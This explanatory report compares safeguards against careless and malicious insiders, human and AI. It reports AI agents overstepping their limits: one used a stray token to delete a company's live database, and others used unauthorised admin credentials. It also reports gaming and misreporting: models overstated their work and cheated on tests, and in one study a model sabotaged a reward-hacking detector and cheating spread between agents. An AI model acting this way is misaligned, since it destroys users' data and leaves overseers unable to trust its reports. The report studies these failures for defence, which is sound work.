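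A later article, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, argues that the evidence is already good enough for organisations to act on. It recommends combining controls with support, for example by giving monitored employees more say over their work, or by pairing sanctions with a confidential way to complain. But in *Our Research*, the SEI's CERT Division still describes proving that positive incentives work as a future task. The measures are probably worth adopting anyway where they are cheap, since fair treatment and good supervision have other benefits.

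None of this research measures honest mistakes. Supported employees may be less tired or more willing to ask for help, but they can still type the wrong address.

Bonuses for good security results can backfire. The company that guarded Y-12 earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in simulated attacks. Investigators later found that its managers had been telling guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target. The bonuses encouraged the company to do well in the tests, whether or not the site was well protected.

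### Blame and the reporting of mistakes

An organisation can't fix a confusing form or a badly labelled drug if nobody admits that it confused them. Aviation encourages people to admit mistakes by treating them differently from deliberate violations. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of errors and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The aviation regulator normally doesn't penalise a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations.

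The number of reports can't show how many accidents the system has prevented, but shared reports can change what organisations do. Nuclear power stations also investigate safety incidents and share the lessons internationally. In 2014, Bunn and Sagan found no comparable system for nuclear security. In a survey they cite, experts in 18 countries named incidents far more often than anything else as a major reason for recent changes to security policy.

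Reports can also stop harm that is already under way. *Phishing in Organizations* found that employees' reports of suspicious emails were an effective and practical way to detect phishing across a company. A report from one alert employee can protect many distracted colleagues, so this works even when most people never report anything.

Many safety experts believe that surveillance and punishment aimed at malicious employees discourage everyone else from admitting mistakes. This is plausible but hard to test, because organisations usually count mistakes by counting reports. Suppose staff at a firm make 100 mistakes a year and report 60. After the firm introduces harsh penalties, they make 90 and report 27. Recorded mistakes fall by 55%, but unreported mistakes rise from 40 to 63.

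Research on hospitals suggests this can happen. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, compared eight nursing units at two hospitals. Units with more supportive managers had higher recorded rates of medication errors. She concluded that nurses in those units felt more able to report and discuss their errors. This was a correlation in a small sample, but one would expect the opposite if the records simply showed who made the most mistakes.

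The evidence against surveillance itself is weaker. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* describes a survey in which insider-risk specialists were significantly concerned that relying too heavily on controls would damage trust and drive away good employees. These are specialists' concerns rather than observations of how employees behave. Monitoring can also reveal mistakes that nobody would have reported, and staff may accept it if managers use the results to fix problems instead of punishing people.

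People sometimes stay silent because acting on a concern is too much trouble, not only because they are afraid. Before Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, he had openly defended suicide bombing to colleagues and supervisors for years. Bunn and Sagan explain that removing an officer was slow and difficult, and that his superiors knew he would soon move to another base, so they gave him good reviews and let him transfer. A simpler removal procedure might have solved this problem, but protecting people who report their own mistakes would not have.

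Removing every consequence could also do harm. In the university study by Hydari and colleagues, people who engaged with the training page after clicking were more likely to click again than people who dismissed it. The researchers suggest that a harmless failure may embolden some employees. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason to tell people clearly what their mistake could have led to, even if nobody punishes them.

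Punishing honest mistakes probably makes people hide them, while the effect of surveillance depends on what managers do with the results. A direct test would compare workplaces that punish mistakes with ones that don't, with observers counting the mistakes as they did at the children's hospital.

### The measures compared

The ratings of evidence in this table refer to measured effects on people, so a measure with sound logic can still have weak evidence.

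| Measure | Effect on negligence | Effect on malice | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing training | Small: 1.7 points fewer clicks in the largest randomised trial here | None expected | Staff time, repeated every year | Strong for phishing, indirect for other mistakes |
| Warnings at the moment of action | Useful, but fades with repetition | Little | Low for each warning, high if there are many | Moderate |
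| Checklists | Sometimes large, sometimes close to zero | Little | A few minutes per task | Mixed |
| Confidential error reporting | Reveals causes that the organisation can fix | Little, unless colleagues report warning signs | Staff to investigate reports, and limits on punishment | Moderate for more reporting, weak for less harm |
| Sanctions | Little on unknowing errors, some on knowing rule-breaking | Probably some | Investigations, and possibly hidden mistakes | Mixed, often based on what people say they would do |
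| Vetting | Little | Some, but misses people who change later | Checks before and during employment | Weak: mainly cases |
| Two-person rule and separation of duties | Some, if the second person really checks | Probably large against a lone insider, small against a conspiracy | A second person's time | Weak: mainly logic and cases |
| Independent double checks | Probably useful, but rarely carried out properly | Some, if the checker is honest | About 6 minutes per medicine | Mixed |
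| Least privilege | Prevents mistakes that need the missing access | Prevents misuse that needs the missing access | Administration, delays and workarounds | Strong logic, weak measurements |
| Backups and emergency plans | Limits damage that can be undone | Similar, if the insider can't disable them; little against theft | Storage, equipment and practice | Strong logic, few measurements |
| Positive incentives | Unknown | Possibly some, by reducing resentment | Management time, sometimes higher pay | Weak: 23 organisations and a simulation |

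## Which safeguards reduce careless harm by AI agents?

A firm can limit an AI agent's access, keep backups and add checks, much as it does with employees, though it can't send the agent on a course or threaten to dismiss it. The database deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 is a useful test of these safeguards because both PocketOS and the company that hosted its data have described how it happened.

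### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest first-hand account is by its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April, an agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment. The agent was Cursor, a coding program, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The loss happened in four steps:

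1. The agent came across login details that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
2. To do so it needed a token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
3. The agent sent a single deletion command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Railway's system accepted the token and didn't ask for confirmation.
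4. The volume held the live database, and its backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Agents often misreport what they did, so its explanation is weak evidence, but it fits the other facts. If the explanation is true, the agent made an honest mistake about the volume. It was also overeager, because nobody had given it that token or asked it to delete anything.

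Crane wrote before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports that the company recovered all of it. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says this took two days. A later report, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), calls the credential a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, but Crane and Abdelwahab, who were directly involved, both describe a Railway token.

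### Written rules and enforced gates

PocketOS had one safeguard, a set of written instructions. According to Crane, both Cursor's own instructions and the project's rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. He concludes that such rules are only advice and that the systems receiving the commands have to enforce the limits.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared written rules with an enforced gate. He gave coding agents a page of rules, a neutral page of similar length or no page, and switched off their usual permission prompts. Three of the agents then did small jobs that could be finished in a forbidden way. One set of jobs closely resembles the PocketOS case. In these, the agent's own token had expired or belonged to the wrong environment, an unrelated file contained a more powerful token, and the documentation described a destructive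 command.

The gate was a filter between the agent and a mock service. It refused any request on a fixed list and contained no AI model.

| Condition | Runs | Runs with a forbidden request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, gate | 45 | 3 | Gate blocked all |
| Written rules, gate | 45 | 2 | Gate blocked all |
| Neutral page, no gate | 45 | 7 | All reached the service, which refused those in 3 runs |

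All five agents that tried to get through the gate were copies of OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. One had written rules against what it was doing and still sent seven requests to the destructive command, including one with an administrator's token from a backup file.

The experiment can't show whether written rules make such attempts rarer. An error in Dhuri's script meant that agents with the rules and agents with no page always ran behind the gate, and the difference of three attempts against two is too small to mean anything. The one hint that rules help is that OpenCode used the stray token successfully in all five of its runs without the rules and in none of its five runs with them, though the gate had to block one attempt.

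Rules also made one agent perform worse. OpenAI's Codex passed 99.0% of Dhuri's hidden tests without the page and 67.7% with it, because it applied one rule to parts of the program where the task didn't call for it. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

The gate's record was perfect partly because Dhuri knew which requests to put on the list. A gate that refused to delete live volumes would have saved PocketOS's database, but someone would have had to think of that command beforehand.

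### Narrow credentials

A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion. Crane says that Railway offered no such token and that every token had full power. Abdelwahab partly disagrees, listing tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, which customers could narrow further to a single environment such as staging. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and he concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious.

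A narrower token of that sort might not have been enough. If Crane needed it to manage the live site's domains, it had to work on the live environment, where the database was. Crane asks for tokens limited to certain types of command, and only that limit would have let him change a domain while stopping the agent from deleting a disk. Abdelwahab also describes a newer connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's machine for an agent to find.

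Tight limits on everything an agent does can make it less successful and more expensive to run. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and coding program on 89 programming tasks, with and without restrictions modelled on those of large organisations. Under the strictest policy, agents had no administrator rights, could reach only approved websites and could change files only in a small workspace. This policy lowered success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised the cost per task by 16% to 167%.

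Seven of the tasks became impossible under this policy. Most of the other losses came from 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, success barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. A firm can therefore find out which jobs the limits will disrupt by trying known solutions under them first. The study measures how much the limits reduce task success, but not how much harm they prevent. Narrowing a single token should reduce success far less.

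Agents rarely gave up when a restriction stopped them. In two tasks examined more closely, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from scratch because the usual download was blocked. A workaround that stays within the limits only wastes money, but the PocketOS agent found a powerful token while looking for a way around an obstacle. Firms that tighten access should therefore remove stray credentials at the same time.

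### Separate test and live systems

PocketOS had a staging environment, but a token the agent could access also worked on the live system. Keeping live credentials off any machine used for testing would have prevented the deletion, even if the agent had made the same wrong guess.

The best evidence for separating test and live databases comes from a reconstruction of the Replit incident, in which agents deleted the records only when the tests shared a database with the live site.

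Keeping the test and live systems separate takes upkeep, because somebody has to maintain two sets of credentials and keep the test system similar enough to the live one for its results to be meaningful. Separation also doesn't help with jobs that have to happen on the live system, such as clearing out old customer records. For those, Abdelwahab points to restricted environments, which ordinary team members can't look inside.

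### Recoverable deletion and independent backups

Recoverable deletion greatly reduces the damage from a mistake, though it doesn't make the mistake less likely. Before the incident, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its website, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated a week after the incident, announced the same 48-hour delay for the API.

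With that delay in place, Crane could probably have recovered his data the same afternoon, since he noticed the loss quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. If he had noticed later, it might have been too late. For example, if an agent deletes a rarely used database at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen.

PocketOS couldn't use its backups at first because they depended on the volume they were supposed to protect. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Abdelwahab says the command made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. Either way, Crane couldn't restore the backups himself, and after 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

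A daily backup in a separate account, with a password the agent couldn't reach, would have limited the loss to one day of bookings. Some Railway customers drew this lesson. In the forum discussion *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, one reported adding a safeguard on top of Railway's standard backups, and another asked for tokens with narrower powers.

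These measures use storage space, and they take some staff time because a firm has to practise restoring a backup to know that it works. Delayed deletion also keeps data that someone may have good reason to erase immediately, and it can be confusing. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes deleting a volume, seeing it still on the list and repeating the command, without realising that the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period. An agent could easily make the same mistake.

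### Confirmation that names the target

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as an approval by text message. The wording of the request also matters. The agent's command identified the exact volume, but only by a string of letters and numbers. A busy person would learn little from a request to approve the deletion of "3d2c42fb", but would be unlikely to misread "Delete the live PocketOS database and all its backups?" In the rebuilt incidents, warnings that stated the consequence also worked best on the agents themselves.

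However, people approve many requests without reading them. In August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users of its coding agent, it published a comparison of human approval with auto mode's classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

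| Result | Human approval | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
| Stopped by this check and missed by the other | 6 | 800 |
| Share stopped early in a session | about 17% | No change with session length |
| Share stopped after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | No change with session length |

A firm that used both checks would have stopped 943 of the commands, only six more than with the classifier alone. The testers added so few because they stopped just 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

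In ordinary use, Anthropic's customers reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic suspects that many people approve prompts by reflex, which is plausible. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because most single commands are harmless and a user may reject a plan just because she prefers another approach. Still, the gap suggests asking people about a few important decisions instead of every command. Too many prompts also lead people to switch them off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

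Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

These results call for caution, partly because Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose own database is at risk. The article doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment. The real sessions weren't a random sample, because Anthropic's safety system had already flagged them. Users had also chosen their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

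Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily. Crane might well have approved a deletion prompt if it had been his sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. A single message from Railway naming the live database would probably have worked much better, though nobody has tested this. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems by hand.

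### A preview of the effects

A command's wording may not reveal what it will do. "make clean", for example, usually deletes temporary files that a program can recreate, but in a badly configured project it could delete the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper, which tries out each command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which has no network connection, and runs the command there.
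2. It records which files the command changed, whether it read passwords and whether it tried to contact another computer.
3. A language model compares a short report of these effects with what the user asked for.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so that it can try something safer.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper and six existing systems on two benchmarks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks, 174 of which involve ordinary mistakes by the agent. The rest involve planted instructions or requests that are dangerous in the circumstances. The second has 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each is paired with a safe version that has the same request and command.

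| Approval system | Harm on SABER | Harm with hidden effects | Safe versions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Observing the effects mattered more than being strict. When the same model was given the whole conversation but no report of effects, it allowed harm in 17.6% of the hidden-effect tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe versions. With predicted effects, it allowed harm in only 3.9% of the tasks but still blocked 61.8% of the safe versions. With observed effects, it blocked 1.0% of the safe versions.

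The advantage didn't extend to SABER's data-destruction tasks, where Caper allowed harm in 14.3% of cases and auto mode in 13.0%, a difference of about one task. Each system attempted each task only once.

Approval typically took 3.2 seconds per command, and the total cost was about 2 cents per task, compared with 0.6 cents without approval. The bigger drawback was that agents safely completed fewer of the SABER tasks, 48.6% with Caper compared with 57.4% without approval, mainly because they declined or paused more often with Caper.

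Caper would have helped PocketOS less than these results suggest. It can restore files in its own workspace, but it can't undo a command that has reached Railway, so it blocks the network during the trial run. Its report would have shown an attempt to contact Railway, but not the resulting loss of a live database. Only Railway could have previewed that loss. Its website already lets customers review pending changes before they take effect, but the agent's command went straight to the API.

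### A log of near misses

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost data through the same command. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong one of two volumes while trying to resolve a conflict between them. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made through the website.

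This was a disaster for that customer and a near miss for every other customer. If Railway had treated it as a near miss and immediately extended the delay to the API, the PocketOS deletion would have been easy to reverse. Railway's staff already knew about the gap, so a log would have helped only if someone had been responsible for acting on it.

Firms should also log blocked actions. Anthropic describes three that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control. In another, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Auto mode's classifier stopped both, but a firm that logs such cases can also remove the agent's power to grant administrative roles, so that it doesn't rely on the classifier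 to block another attempt.

The entries should come from the gate or the service, not from the agent's summary of its work. In Dhuri's experiment, OpenCode successfully used the stray token in nine runs, and in three of those the final message didn't mention it.

Reading the log takes time. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about one session in ten includes a blocked action, and most of the blocked actions may be trivial. Public registers let more people share the work and learn the lessons. The AI Incident Database lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, so other hosting companies can check whether their own services have the same weakness.

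### If the agent had meant harm

Most of these safeguards would still have been worth having if the PocketOS agent had wanted to destroy the database, but some depend much more than others on the agent having good intentions.

| Safeguard | Effect on a deliberate agent | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | None | The agent's willingness to follow them |
| Enforced gate | Stops the listed commands | No other command does the same damage |
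| Narrow credentials | Strong | No more powerful token within reach |
| Separate live system | Strong during test work | No live credentials on the test system |
| Delayed deletion | Strong against deletion | The agent can't cancel the delay, and someone notices in time |
| Independent backups | Strong against deletion | The agent can't reach or corrupt the copies |
| Human confirmation | Uncertain | The service, not the agent, describes the target |
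| Preview of effects | Uncertain, since neither benchmark includes an agent that adapts to Caper | The command behaves the same way in the trial run |
| Near-miss log | Weak before the first attempt, useful afterwards | The agent can't edit the log |

As with employees, limits on access are the most reliable safeguard. Delayed deletion and backups protect against sabotage but not theft. In October 2026, an attacker broke into Railway's own systems. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) states that the attacker obtained and decrypted some customers' variables from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. These variables are settings that often include passwords and access keys.

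## Can one deliberate act outweigh many careless ones?

Some safeguards cost more if they have to hold against an agent that is trying to defeat them. A firm deciding how much of that extra cost to pay has to compare frequent, moderate losses from careless acts with a rare and possibly enormous loss from a deliberate one.

### The break-even probability

In the Ponemon Institute's figures for human insiders, the average organisation has 13.8 negligent incidents a year at $747,107 each, or about $10.3 million. A deliberate act has the same expected loss when

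p × L = $10.3 million

where p is the probability that it happens in a given year and L is the damage it would do. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing $10.3 billion therefore costs as much, on average, as all the negligence.

| Damage from one deliberate act | Yearly probability at which it matches negligence |
|---|---|
| $100 million | about 1 in 10 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 97 |
| $10.3 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
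| $100 billion | 1 in 9,700 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 97,000 |

Few firms have $10 billion to lose, but much of the damage could fall on other people, for instance if an agent sabotaged a power grid.

But nobody can measure probabilities this small. If 354 organisations, the number Ponemon studied, all went a year without a deliberate catastrophe, we could be 95% confident only that the yearly probability per organisation was below 3 ÷ 354, or 0.85%. At $10.3 billion per catastrophe, the expected loss could still be as high as $87 million a year, more than eight times the cost of negligence. Ruling out a probability above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 organisation-years without a deliberate catastrophe.

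We would learn little about AI agents even from 3,000 clean years. If 3,000 firms run the same model, their experience is closer to one test of whether it schemes than to 3,000 separate tests. Developers also replace their models every few months, and an old model's good behaviour is only indirect evidence about its successor.

Two sensible people could therefore look at the same clean record and disagree a thousandfold about the risk. If a pessimist puts the yearly probability of a $10.3 billion loss at one in 100 and an optimist puts it at one in 100,000, their expected yearly losses are $103 million and $103,000. A manager who thinks the pessimist has a 10% chance of being right and the optimist a 90% chance should still expect to lose about $10.4 million a year, slightly more than negligence costs. The weakness of this reasoning is that it works for any disaster that is bad enough, so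 the manager needs some positive reason to take the pessimist seriously.

Searches of agents' records can also miss serious incidents. When Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests and found three cases of Claude breaking into real outside systems, it missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, across about 481 million transcripts, which sent 9.2 million for closer review and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. That search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would probably have missed sabotage that stayed inside the company. In all four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so a false belief probably explains at least part of what it did.

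Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

### Four large human losses

The break-even calculation compares ordinary negligence with an extreme act of malice, but four well-documented cases suggest that carelessness can also have extreme results.

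In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced that unauthorised trades by one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had cost it €4.9 billion. He had built up bets of about €50 billion on share indexes and hidden them behind fictitious trades. The bank closed the bets over three days in a falling market. Its inspectors later found that its controls had raised more than 70 alerts without exposing him. Kerviel deliberately broke the rules and deceived his employer, but he was hoping for a profit.

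In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and deliberately flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not get back in because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out. The BEA, the French air accident investigator, concluded that the co-pilot had planned the crash. On the previous flight that day, also while the captain was out, he had briefly set the autopilot's altitude to 100 feet several times.

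In August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost over $460 million through an honest mistake in installing software. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, a technician left the new software off one of eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. An obsolete function on that server then began sending erroneous orders. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent out more than four million. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them.

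On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. CrowdStrike said the update required 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, and Windows machines crashed when they tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's estimate. Delta Air Lines told investors that it lost about $380 million in revenue and spent another $170 million. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses.

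| Case | What the person intended | Loss | Equivalent in years of average negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Société Générale | A secret, forbidden bet that paid off | €4.9 billion (about $7.2 billion) | 700 |
| Germanwings | To destroy the plane | 150 lives | – |
| Knight Capital | A routine software installation | $460 million | 45 |
| CrowdStrike, Delta's share only | A routine security update | $550 million | 53 |

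Four hand-picked cases can't show whether carelessness or malice causes more disasters, but they do show that malice isn't the only cause. Aviation's deadliest accident happened in Tenerife in 1977, when a KLM crew began their take-off without clearance and hit another jumbo jet, killing 583 people.

A careless act usually causes a catastrophe only if it happens in an unlucky place, whereas the co-pilot could choose when to act. In software, a careless act is much more likely to happen in such a place. CrowdStrike's error reached millions of machines because the company sent them all the same file, and a mistake by one widely used model could spread in a similar way.

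The estimate for carelessness therefore needs to include extreme losses too. Ponemon's $10.3 million is mainly the cost of routine investigation and cleanup. If a firm also had a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that cost $5.4 billion, its expected loss from carelessness would rise by about half. That probability is as hard to measure as the probability of sabotage.

Two risks can also have the same expected loss when only one of them could destroy the firm. A large firm can pay $10.3 million every year, but Knight needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days, and a rival took it over the next year. A firm that couldn't survive a loss should spend more than the expected loss to avoid it, whether a saboteur or a technician would cause it.

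### Poor work that passes for good

A similar dispute concerns the largest loss anyone discusses, humanity permanently losing control of AI. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) argues that scheming accounts for a fairly small part of this risk and careless work for much more.

His argument distinguishes two stages of AI. Early transformative AI is roughly as capable as people and can greatly speed up research. Superintelligence comes later, is far more capable, and will probably kill or permanently disempower everyone unless somebody first solves some hard technical problems. Supporters of control hope to use the early AI, under close guard, to solve those problems. Wentworth thinks that this is where things most likely go wrong:

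1. A company asks its early AI to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.
2. The AI produces what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong.
3. The researchers can't test the answer, because testing it would mean building a superintelligence and risking death.
4. They believe they have solved the problem, and the company goes ahead.

Even without scheming, the AI might flatter the researchers by arguing for their favourite ideas. If they ask it to look for flaws in its own proposal, it may find arguments that convince them, since that is easier than solving the problem. Proving that the AI isn't scheming would not make its answer correct.

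Wentworth accepts 2% to 20% as a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully, but he expects most of the danger to come from other sources. Adding more stages between early AI and superintelligence doesn't change his conclusion, because each generation would have to solve the safety problems of the next.

One reader turned the argument into arithmetic. Suppose that humanity has a 10% chance of disaster in the first stage and a 99% chance in the second. The chance of surviving both is

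0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9%

If a billion dollars spent on control cut the first risk to 5%, the chance of survival would rise from 0.9% to 0.95%. Spending the same money on making superintelligence safe might cut the second risk to 98%, which would raise the chance of survival to 1.8%. The second investment would do 18 times as much good, although the reader concluded that both were well worthwhile. The ranking depends on these figures, which are all invented. If each stage carried a 10% risk and a billion dollars could halve either one, the two investments would be equally good.

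Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of control, replied that Wentworth had fairly described the main limitations of control but hadn't shown that it deserves less than, say, 20% of safety research. He thinks it is robustly good to stop early AIs from escaping or carrying out large-scale sabotage of research. An escaped AI might, for instance, push developers into building a superintelligence they couldn't control. His view of control also includes getting useful research out of an AI that is trying to sabotage that research, and he expects control to deal with some threats that don't involve scheming. He admitted he had never justified a numerical estimate of how much control matters.

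About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris hadn't really answered each other. He expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. They hadn't debated that disagreement. Others who work on control hold views in between. One of them attributed about half of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to scheming, and expected that share to shrink once developers used control, because more of the remaining failures would come from people not understanding what their AIs were doing.

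Wentworth's scenario is a strong reason to doubt that the worst outcomes require malice, but it offers little support for the usual safeguards against careless agents. A gate can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it can't stop managers from making a harmful decision after reading a convincing but mistaken report.

### Overstated work by current models

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris's at Redwood Research, described behaviour in existing models that resembles Wentworth's slop. He had mostly been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. They overstated what they had achieved, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When the work was very hard and no program could check it, they often cheated without making that clear. On some sets of tasks they cheated well over half the time.

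Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, had a similar experience when he wrote a paper with Claude. He asked for a plot with uncertainty bands calculated in the standard way. Claude decided that one source of uncertainty was too large and dropped it, then adjusted the curve to make it look smoother. When Schwartz asked it to check for mistakes, it found none.

Greenblatt found that a second copy of the model could catch much of this, though not reliably. Some write-ups wrongly persuaded the reviewer that the work had succeeded, occasionally even after he had told the reviewer what kind of cheating to look for. When an agent chose its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. Runs in which the agent cheated could also look better than honest ones, because the agent claimed more.

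Greenblatt doesn't think the models were pursuing a secret goal. He thinks they behaved this way because training rewards work that looks successful, and on tasks that are hard to grade, looking successful is easier than succeeding. This produces habits and motivated reasoning, which he suspects are closer to a subconscious drive than to a plan. A researcher at an AI company replied that current models don't scheme or persistently pursue malign goals, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed that they generally do, but was less sure that they never take steps to cover up their mistakes.

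His evidence is one expert's experience of unusually demanding work, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it would very likely persist where even human experts disagree about what good work looks like. This is often true of safety research, which is why he worries about handing it over to AI. Companies have a stronger commercial reason to fix careless programming, which their customers notice, than to fix subtle errors that nobody can detect.

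### Reasons to keep an adversary in mind

Scheming still matters. The clean record of current models is reassuring only if a scheming model would have shown itself by now, and a capable one might be waiting. Average miss rates fail against an adversary for the same reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists related gaps in the company's own case for safety. Anthropic's models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

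A second reason is that careless habits might turn into deliberate misconduct during training. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those cheats.

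The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the point when it was cheating successfully in more than 2% of attempts, it also started to do worse on every test of misaligned behaviour. It gave deceptive answers, pretended to share its developers' aims, and became more willing to take harmful actions when working as an agent. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately made the tool less effective in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation but not in all its work as an agent.

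When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. A plausible interpretation is that repeatedly breaking rules teaches a model to break rules in general, whereas cheating with permission teaches it only that particular behavior.

The researchers set out to produce this behaviour, and two models Anthropic had released, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed none of it on the same tests. Even so, their result undermines a strict separation between the two kinds of risk. If rewarding forbidden shortcuts makes sabotage more likely, a developer that tolerates overeager behaviour because each instance does little harm may be raising p in the break-even sum. An increase in forbidden shortcuts would then be worth investigating even if they were easy to clean up.

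### Cheating that spreads between agents

Misconduct can also increase without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct solution could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to satisfy a test and told agents to say so if they couldn't finish. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which a program had labelled as accepted or rejected.

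The results below are for GPT-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments.

| What the agent had in front of it | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A team record that was still empty | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

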